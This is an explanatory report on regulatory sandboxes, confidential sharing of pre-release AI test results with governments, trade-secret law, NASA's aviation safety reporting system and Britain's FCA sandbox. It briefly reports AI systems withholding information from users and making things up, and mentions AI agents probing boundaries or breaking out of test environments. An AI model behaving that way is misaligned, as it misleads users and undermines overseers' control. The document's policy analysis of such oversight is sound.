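# Regulatory sandboxes and confidential sharing of pre-release AI test results with governments

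## What supervised testing and confidential sharing mean

A government has two main ways to learn how an AI system behaves before the public can use it. It can admit the developer to a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. It can also get early access to the system, or to the developer's own test results, and agree to keep what it learns confidential. Either way, it depends heavily on the developer, who knows far more about an unreleased system than any official. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of this knowledge remains proprietary, and commercial considerations often make it hard for developers to share their risk assessments. This gap in knowledge is widest for systems that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot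 independently find out which of these systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

The results most useful to an official are also the ones a developer has most reason to hide. If a model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, a security agency would want to know at once, but the developer may fear a delayed launch, a lawsuit or bad publicity. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists fears that keep such results from governments, including poor security outside the company, the loss of trade secrets and damage to reputation. It also notes that if a model can infer classified information, such as nuclear secrets, people who handle its output might face criminal penalties. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds the fear of legal liability and proposes safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability arising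 from its participation in a reporting scheme.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 applied the idea to AI. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) reproduces the Act's definition. A competent authority, meaning the national body that supervises the sandbox, sets up a controlled framework in which a firm may develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, in real-world conditions where appropriate, for a limited time. The work follows a sandbox plan in which the firm and the authority agree on the aims, methods and conditions of the testing.

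Supervision separates a sandbox from a test bed, which is a place to try out technology. A wbc-rti.info summary of *Regulatory learning in the EU*, 2023 guidance from the European Commission, describes test beds as focused on technology and not necessarily including a regulatory component. Ahern argues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that immature systems belong in a laboratory or test bed, and cites OECD advice that sandboxes work best for products at levels 7 to 9 of the usual nine-level scale of technical readiness. At those levels, a firm has a nearly finished product and its open questions are mostly legal.

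A sandbox also doesn't give a firm a licence to sell. Under the AI Act, the authority gives the participant an exit report describing what was done and learned. The bodies that later check the product against the Act must take this report into account in the firm's favour and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent, but the report creates no presumption that the product complies. The case for withholding that presumption comes from Ahern, who writes that critics of financial sandboxes have long worried about "risk-washing", in which a firm's participation gives customers a false impression of safety. Without the presumption, however, firms may have to do the same work twice.

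Supervised testing also differs from legal advice. The European Banking Authority (2023) distinguishes a sandbox from an innovation hub, a contact point where firms put questions to a regulator and receive non-binding guidance. The regulator can give this guidance from a written description of a product, but a sandbox requires the product itself and a testing plan that the regulator has agreed to and monitors.

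Sandboxes often offer regulatory relief, such as a temporary waiver or a promise not to enforce a named rule, but this is optional. Training slides from the Interoperable Europe Academy (2025) state explicitly that a sandbox need not include any exemption. Some financial regulators are willing to relax rules case by case, while others do not address the question.

### Pre-deployment evaluation and the levels of access

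A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system's abilities, failures or safeguards before its release. It can take place inside a sandbox, but most prominent examples do not involve one. They concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The testers usually look for dangerous abilities rather than checking compliance with a particular rule. Developers can give testers very different things, which the table lists roughly from least to most sensitive.

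| What the developer hands over | What an official can do with it | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of results | Read the developer's conclusions | Little, since the developer chooses the words |
| Full results | Check scores, methods and thresholds | Showing where the model is weak and what its training aimed at |
| Test transcripts (the prompts and the model's answers) | Judge the answers afresh and look for missed failures | Spreading harmful outputs, or prompts that defeat the safeguards |
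| Access through an interface | Run tests of the government's own choosing | Findings that the developer did not expect and cannot control |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse | Putting a tool for attackers in other hands |
| The weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | Run, alter and inspect the model without the developer | Losing the product itself |

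An official relies less on the developer's word in the lower rows of the table. A summary may be accurate but leave out the test that mattered. With transcripts, an outsider can dispute the developer's scoring, but only on questions the developer thought to ask.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the more sensitive half of this range into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model on new examples. A developer can provide some of these deeper tools through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on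 its own machines, so testers can inspect a model closely without receiving a copy of it.

Besides access to the model, Charnock and colleagues consider what the tester learns about training data, safeguards and internal results, and how long the tester has, which ranges from no time before release to more than 20 working days. They combine model access and information into three levels and suggest matching the level to the stakes. Testers would get black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, and white-box access and comprehensive information for a model that marks a step change in ability. The main argument for deeper testing is that a hurried or shallow test can miss dangerous abilities. Most outside evaluations have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

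### Trade secrets in official hands

Even a bare table of test results can reveal a developer's methods and plans. Suppose a developer sends an agency the hacking scores of three successive versions of an unreleased model. The score hardly changes between versions one and two, then doubles in version three, and the developer explains in a note that it added practice on simulated break-ins between versions two and three. A competitor who saw this would learn which training method works without paying for its own experiments. The launch date is even easier to guess. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a schedule like that, anyone who learns that testing has begun can infer that the release is probably near. Charnock and colleagues also warn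 that a skilled tester can infer a model's size and architecture from its next-word probabilities.

Information of this kind can qualify as a trade secret, a term that EU and US law define in much the same way. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that people in the relevant field not generally know the information or have ready access to it, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The United States Code, in *§1839. Definitions* (2021), likewise requires reasonable measures to protect secrecy and economic value that comes from it, and explicitly covers methods, processes and program code. Neither law grants a monopoly, so a rival may lawfully make the same discovery independently or take apart a product it bought lawfully. Some of the secrecy around a pre-release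 test is therefore short-lived. A launch date is worthless to competitors after the launch, though a training method may hold its value for years.

A trade secret can keep its legal protection after a company shares it with an official, but, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it loses that protection when it is disclosed to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The case closely parallels AI testing because it concerned safety data. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish much of this material and use it in judging competitors' applications. The Court held that safety data can be a trade secret, that a trade secret can be property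 under the Constitution, and that the government may owe compensation if it takes that property.

Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when the company submitted each set of data. Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not address disclosure of safety data, and the Court found that Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. A general criminal statute punished federal employees for unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets, but the Court refused to read it as a guarantee of confidentiality. From October 1972 to September 1978 companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law forbade the agency to disclose them, so a later disclosure could amount to a taking of property. After that the amended law expressly allowed publication of safety data, and a company that still submitted data in return for permission to sell its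 product could not claim a taking. The lesson for an AI developer is to get a promise of confidentiality in writing before sharing results. Even a good promise gives limited protection, because the remedy in *Monsanto* was money, which does not make a published method secret again.

European law has a similar result by different means. The European Union's trade secrets directive treats disclosure of a trade secret as lawful wherever the law requires or allows it, so a company cannot use the directive to resist a legal duty to report. Officials who receive the secret must still follow any confidentiality duties in other laws, such as the one in the AI Act. But the directive also does not override rules that require or allow authorities to publish what businesses send them.

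### How a secret can still escape

Public-records laws, which let citizens demand government documents, are the most visible route to disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to the Department of Justice, courts read "trade secret" narrowly here, so a test report may have to rely on the second category. Under the department's *Step-by-Step Guide*, that category covers only information the company customarily keeps private. Such information is protected if the government gave an assurance of confidentiality. It is also protected without one, unless the government indicated at the time that it would publish. This differs from Monsanto's claim for compensation, where the lack of an assurance counted against the company.

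An ongoing lawsuit shows how much the government may try to withhold. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on September 1, 2026 for documents about the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government replied on October 30 that all 30 records it had found were exempt. It cited Exemption 4, along with other grounds, for 28 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These were messages that named partners cleared for early access to a model, so the lawsuit does not show how test results would be treated.

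What people know is harder to control than documents. An official or contractor who has spent a year testing one company's models may go to work for another. The EU directive expressly states that trade-secret protection is no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills they have honestly acquired. In American law, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret* draws a comparable line, allowing that facts an employee has merely memorised may be trade secrets but treating personal skills separately. A good deal of know-how, such as a sense of which training approaches failed, falls between a memorised fact and a skill. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who serve several companies at once may unintentionally carry such knowledge between them. One safeguard is a clean team, a group whose members may see confidential material but take no part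 in their organisation's competitive decisions.

A developer's secrets can also spread between government agencies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body, housed within the standards agency NIST. Evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, according to NIST's statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This makes sense because other departments hold the expertise on nuclear and biological weapons. But each department that joins increases the number of people and computers with access to the secrets, and one agency's promise of confidentiality protects the developer only if it binds the others. *Monsanto* shows a subtler risk, that an agency can use one firm's data to assess a rival's product without publishing that data.

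The remaining route is theft, by criminals or foreign states. Here the developer compares the government's security with its own. The potential harm rises steeply towards the bottom of the table, from embarrassment if a summary is stolen to a working copy of the model in the thief's hands if the weights are. Charnock and colleagues think leaks through outside testers are unlikely and recommend precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises. These take staff time, which is scarce in the weeks before a launch.

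### Two traditions and four questions

Sandboxes and early-access agreements developed separately and serve different companies. Sandboxes began in financial regulation, where they helped newcomers deal with rules written for banks. The AI Act similarly gives priority to small and medium-sized European firms and start-ups. Its sandboxes are mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. A typical entrant might be a small company with software that filters job applications.

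Early-access agreements began with national-security worries about a few very large models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and the agreements then covered every major American frontier developer, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI issues no licences.

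The two traditions can still be compared, because any scheme for testing or sharing before release has to settle the same four matters:

1. Who sees what? This covers both the level of access and the list of readers, which may run from one team in one agency to several departments and their contractors.
2. Who may publish? The authority, the developer or an outside tester may hold that right, and the developer may be able to demand redaction, the removal of passages before others see the document.
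3. What does the developer gain? A sandbox offers advice and sometimes relief from a rule. Monsanto's reward was permission to sell. A frontier developer that lets CAISI test its model gets expert scrutiny, some of it informed by classified knowledge.
4. What happens to a bad result? Under the AI Act, testing in a sandbox should stop if it uncovers a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, though participants who act in good faith are safe from fines under the Act. NIST's statement on the CAISI agreements speaks of "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty.

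## Aviation's confidential safety reports and the incentive to disclose

The best-known scheme for getting people to report their own failures to a government is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which passes on the lessons without the names. The reports concern incidents in service rather than tests before release, but a pilot who has broken a rule unnoticed faces much the same choice as a developer with an unwelcome test result. Both can keep quiet and hope nobody finds out, or tell an official and risk the consequences.

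### Why pilots report to NASA

The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

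The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, except in cases of crimes, accidents and reckless conduct. Pilots didn't trust the promise. The programme received no reports in its first six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA, and the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to fine or ground anybody, to collect the reports instead. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites congressional testimony that the volume of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. That figure is hard to reconcile with AOPA's count of zero, but both accounts describe a large increase.

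The FAA had already offered leniency in 1975, so leniency alone can't explain the jump. The main change in 1976 was who received the reports, though stronger assurances of anonymity and the backing of pilots' and controllers' organisations probably helped too. Leniency still seems to matter. Eisenbraun describes an FAA scheme for reporting near collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. When the FAA withdrew immunity, reports fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the scheme.

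### How a report loses its names, and what the reporter gets

Every report form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clear up a point. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify a person or a company, and eventually destroy the original. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the FAA will not ask for identifying information, that NASA will not hand it over, and that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

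The reporter gets two kinds of protection. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, calls them use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity means that the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. Transactional immunity applies when the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example because a controller saw it on radar. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip, and the FAA imposes no fine or licence suspension, though it may still record a violation. This second protection has four conditions:

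- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA forwards them with the names attached, sending reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and informs the FAA in both cases. The system therefore protects people who report honest mistakes that ended without serious harm.

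Under the original waiver, one timely report protected everybody involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing it. According to Bond's figures, reported by Eisenbraun, the agency completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver blocked another 116. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Aviation groups answered that abuse was rare. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries to NASA from 1978, only 175 matched a report on file. The two sides settled on a waiver that covers only the person who files, and wrote the ban on using reports into regulation.

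Reynard, who directed the system, thought this compromise had probably saved it. He believed a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties, but he considered the ban on using reports essential. The number of reports has grown since 1979, which shows that the system could survive a narrower waiver, but nobody has tried running it without one.

### What the reports changed, and what they cannot show

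By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. It had also sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations able to fix a hazard. NASA cannot order them to fix it, but they often do. In one case Eisenbraun describes, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. In 2023 an alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA says its reports also contributed considerably to a broader change, the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

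Most of these fixes are cheap, and each started with a problem that a single airline or airport might not have recognised as part of a pattern. Nobody knows how many lives the fixes saved. Reynard thinks it reasonable to assume that the system has prevented accidents, but concedes that an accident that didn't happen can't be documented.

The reports also cannot show how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to report it than one who thinks nobody did. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that the reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. The FAA advises against using them to work out trends. Intake rose from about 66,000 reports in 2020 to 106,000 in 2023, and NASA called the 2023 surge a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to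 AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may be right, but the recovery of air traffic after the pandemic or an increase in mistakes would also raise the count. NASA also doesn't verify the reports. An AI version would have the same limits. Officials could learn that a kind of failure exists, but not how often it occurs or which company's models are safest.

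Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said a voluntary reporting system held data the FAA could have used at any time, FlightGlobal reported. Her investigators counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 that airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport. The FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. An investigator also told the board that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

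### When silence gives bad news away

An economic argument suggests that this protection should be unnecessary. People may reveal even unfavourable information voluntarily, because an audience will read silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately showed this in 1981, and economists call the result "unraveling".

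Suppose many developers each know their model's safety score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average score of 50, so any developer scoring above 50 would do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, customers know that the silent ones score below 50 and assume an average of 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and at each lower average, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

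The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that the audience can check the score, and that the audience knows the developer has one. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some developers have no result to publish, a developer with a bad result can withhold it and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose that 25 of 100 developers, chosen at random, never ran the test. The other 75 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, the 50 developers with scores above about 33 publish. The silent group consists of the 25 that never tested, whose models would average 50, and 25 that are hiding scores averaging about 17. Customers cannot tell them apart, so they assume that each silent developer's model would score the group's average, about 33. A developer with a score of 20 is therefore better off staying silent than publishing.

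The cut-off falls as the audience becomes surer that a result exists. If 96 of the 100 had run the test, only those with scores below about 17 would stay silent. A rule that made developers list the tests they had run, without the scores, would therefore lead some of them to disclose bad scores voluntarily. But a developer that expects a bad score might then decide not to run the test.

Outsiders often don't know what AI companies have found. OpenAI recently revealed six previously unpublished incidents from the preceding six months, including cases in which its systems withheld information from users or made things up. It admitted that it had reported less systematically and less often than it should have, according to *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Before the announcement, the public had no reason to take the company's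 silence about those incidents as a bad sign.

### The cost of telling and the cost of silence

Disclosure also has costs, which can outweigh the risk of discovery. For example, a developer might find a hidden flaw before release and have to decide whether to tell the government. The numbers in this example are invented and in millions of dollars.

If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the flaw surfaces and costs it 20, so the expected cost of silence is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If it discloses, it gets expert help worth 1, but pays a guaranteed penalty of 5 and loses 3 through a delayed launch. A 2% chance of a leak costing 100 adds an expected cost of 2. The expected cost of disclosure is therefore 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9, which is more than the cost of silence, so a developer that cares only about money stays silent.

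| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5, 30% chance of discovery | 6 | 9 | Silence, by 3 |
| No penalty, 30% chance of discovery | 6 | 4 | Disclosure, by 2 |
| Penalty of 5, 60% chance of discovery | 12 | 9 | Disclosure, by 3 |

Protection from penalties and better inspection can thus substitute for each other. In this example, cutting the penalty by 1 has the same effect on the developer's choice as raising the chance of discovery by five percentage points. The developer does better to disclose once the chance of discovery passes 45% with the full penalty, or 20% with none. An agency with few inspectors might therefore do better to waive penalties for what companies report, as the EU's AI Act does when it shields good-faith sandbox participants from fines. Better data security also helps, but even with no risk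 of a leak, the developer would expect to lose 7 by disclosing and 6 by staying silent.

The table leaves out a drawback of forgiveness. A company that expects no penalty for a flaw has less reason to prevent it, which was essentially Bond's objection to the pilots' waiver. The value of protection can also depend on inspection. The waiver is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA might find out about the violation even if the pilot doesn't report it.

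### Proposals to copy the model for AI

Several groups want something similar for AI. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incident reports, inspired partly by the aviation system. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes letting contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. It argues that existing AI incident databases, which lack legal guarantees of confidentiality, mostly collect cases the media have already covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites the aviation system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting.

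Others want to combine protection with a duty to report. European aviation law provides for both mandatory and voluntary reports, requires identifying details to be removed and avoids punishing the reporter. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the incident reports that the AI Act requires. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a related argument by Chatzipanagiotis for separating incident reporting from liability and having independent authorities investigate.

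In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed the technology industry's own version, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft calls for confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, joint analysis to learn rather than assign blame, and governance that no single vendor controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have to notify affected organisations by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for customers. One security specialist told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes cases where an AI agent probes a boundary and fails to get through. Many bad results in pre-release tests are near misses of this kind.

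SAFE differs from the aviation model on publication. NASA keeps each reporter's identity secret, but anyone can search its database and read its monthly bulletin. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot objects that the SAFE draft makes publication of its findings subject to safety considerations without saying whose safety it means, so companies could use the phrase to hide embarrassing findings.

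Anonymity is the hardest part to copy. The United States has many airlines and a very large number of pilots, so a report without names could have come from almost anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If an anonymous report described a new model that broke out of its test environment, people in the industry could probably guess whose model it was from the date and test method. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains a good number of reports. With so few companies, those categories would have to be very broad. The reports would also lose the detail that makes the aviation system useful, since Reynard valued the pilots' own accounts mainly for explaining why something went wrong.

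Commercial rivalry further weakens the incentive to disclose. A pilot's report of a confusing runway sign reveals little about the airline's business, but a detailed account of how a model acquired a dangerous skill may show competitors how to train a model with the same skill. NASA warned of a milder form of this problem in reporting schemes run by individual airlines, where companies may be tempted to suppress information that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. *Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions that fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention.

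The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that rivals can cooperate when one company's accident would damage them all. Its example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry founded in December 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. But most American electric utilities then had local monopolies, so they risked losing few customers by admitting faults to one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

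These objections apply most strongly to sharing reports among companies. A confidential report to a government agency doesn't have to be anonymous, because the law can forbid the agency to punish the sender or pass the report to competitors. Reynard's essential condition, the ban on using reports for enforcement, could therefore work for AI even though anonymity mostly cannot. Developers would still have to trust an agency that knows who they are, and the FAA never gained that trust from pilots.

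## Britain's sandboxes for finance and medical devices

Hundreds of British firms have asked to test new products under the supervision of a regulator that can punish them, although American pilots would not report to an agency with that power. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and disciplines financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applications in June 2016. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, started a sandbox for medical AI in 2024. The two regulators offer firms different benefits and publish very different amounts of information about the results.

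### How the FCA's sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury, proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The proposal addressed the problem that a start-up usually needs authorisation before it can sell a regulated financial service, but may not know whether the service works until it has customers.

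The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entry. The firm must carry out or support financial services business in the UK, its idea must be genuinely innovative, and consumers must stand to benefit. It must also need the sandbox and be ready to test. Each applicant submits a testing plan, and FCA staff help promising applicants refine theirs. The FCA admits a firm only once they have agreed on the plan, so much of the supervision happens before formal entry.

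A case officer then helps the firm run the test and works out with it which rules apply. The FCA also has four formal tools:

- A restricted authorisation lets an unlicensed firm carry out the regulated activities in its test, up to the volumes set in the testing plan.
- Individual guidance explains how the FCA interprets particular rules in the firm's case.
- A waiver lifts or changes a particular rule for the firm.
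- A no enforcement action letter promises that the FCA will not discipline the firm over the agreed test.

The FCA has used restricted authorisation most often, because most entrants were start-ups without a licence. The cap on volume also limits the damage a bad product can do. Every firm needs a plan for ending the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product, such as extra capital, simulated attacks on the firm's computer systems, or a qualified adviser's review of automated financial advice.

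One firm tested sending money from Britain to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. In many tests of this kind, the FCA made firms guarantee a full refund if money went missing. Firms also found problems while the sums at stake were small, including swings in the value of digital currencies and uncertainty about how long a transfer would take.

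At the end of the test, the firm gives the FCA a final report on the outcome and what it plans to do next. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it admits, but its 2017 review describes individual tests without naming the firms. Competitors can therefore find out which firms took part more easily than which firms' products performed poorly.

The first two cohorts drew 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had started testing by October 2017. Some of the others never secured the business partners they needed. Three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those moved towards a wider launch. Around a third of the first cohort's testers significantly changed their business model because of what they learned, and one firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. The FCA treats these figures as signs of success, but they mostly describe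 commercial progress, and a launch doesn't show that customers were better off with the product.

Admission has since become much rarer. In a reply to a public-records request, the FCA (2026) counted 578 applications and 168 acceptances from 2016 to the end of 2022, a rate of 29%. In 2023 it accepted 4 of 51. The drop began after the seventh and last cohort, in 2021. The FCA accepted only two of the next 77 applications. The cause could be stricter selection, weaker applications, or good applicants moving to the FCA's other services.

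### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

Investors may hesitate to fund a firm if they don't know whether its product is legal. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined whether the sandbox eased this problem. They collected data on the capital that British financial-technology firms raised from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. The data identified individual investors and included each firm's age, size, industry, location and chief executive's background. Over this period, 118 firms entered the sandbox in five cohorts.

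A plain comparison of firms inside and outside the sandbox would mislead, because the FCA picks promising firms. Cornelli and colleagues therefore began by comparing firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the entrants:

effect = (entrants after − entrants before) − (others after − others before)

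Suppose that firms in the November 2016 cohort raised an average of $1 million in the year before entry and $1.5 million in the year after. Over the same two years, firms that would not enter until December 2017 went from $1 million to $1.3 million. The entrants' funding rose by $0.5 million, but $0.3 million of that would probably have come anyway, so the method credits the sandbox with $0.2 million. (These numbers are invented.)

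In the real data, the capital firms raised increased by 14% to 15% over the two years after entry, relative to later entrants. Cornelli and colleagues then compared entrants with firms that never entered, matched on age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, and found an almost identical increase of 15.1%. This amounted to about $700,000, and the probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The result held under several other matching methods and after allowing for changes in how much each investor was spending. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports positive effects on firms' survival and patenting.

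Cornelli and colleagues think admission works partly as a stamp of approval. Small and young firms, which investors find hardest to judge, gained most. Admission also brought in more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from outside the UK, who would know less about the firm. Some of the benefit also seems to come from the case officer's help with regulation, since firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law.

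None of this shows that the products were safe, since a harmful product can attract investment if it is profitable. The effect on funding was also strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and by the fourth it was too small to distinguish from zero. Because a test lasts six months, much of the response came before firms had submitted their final reports. Investors were probably reacting to the FCA's choice of firm rather than to test results. This resembles the risk-washing that Ahern describes, with investors in place of customers.

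Fundraising also does not measure what the regulator learned. Evidence of learning would be a rule the FCA changed because of a test, or a risk it caught earlier than it otherwise would have. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to assess the sandbox's effects on consumers or financial stability.

Selection could also inflate the 15% estimate. The FCA requires firms to be ready to test, and a firm at that stage may be about to seek funding anyway. Comparing them with later entrants doesn't fully solve this, because the later entrants may have been less far along. Matching has a similar weakness, since two firms of the same age in the same city and industry can have very different products. In the study's favour, early and late entrants had followed similar funding trends beforehand, and the date of entry was unrelated to any firm characteristic that Cornelli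 and colleagues could observe, though they could not observe how close each firm was to a funding round.

Participants have been less positive about the regulatory help. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports on a survey of current and past participants by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance. Most firms supported the FCA's aims but found the authorisation process daunting. Their complaint is about how hard it is to take part, so it and the estimated effect on funding could both be right. Firms with little legal knowledge may struggle most with the paperwork and also gain most from a case officer.

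### The FCA's two services for AI

The FCA now runs two more schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, announced in 2025, is for firms the FCA describes as still in the discovery and experiment phase. AI Live Testing is for systems closer to everyday use.

The Supercharged Sandbox received 132 applications for its first cohort and 199 for its second, according to *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic* (Duncan, 2026). The second cohort began on July 13, 2026 and has access until December 31. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page lists 19 participants, among them the pension provider Scottish Widows, the payments company TrueLayer and the debt charity Money Advice Trust. Their projects include fraud detection, financial inclusion and payments made by AI agents.

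Participants must present their work at a showcase for industry and regulators, which the FCA scheduled for November 25 and 26. The FCA warns that taking part does not mean it approves of a product. Admission to this scheme should therefore mean less to investors and customers than admission to the original sandbox, where a firm may receive a licence to trade.

The first cohort held its showcase in January 2026. In the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026), one participant describes getting access to the regulator's data and other innovators. Another says financial firms half expect a regulator to say no to new uses of AI, and welcomes the chance to experiment before spending much time and money. These comments show why firms apply, but they are not test results.

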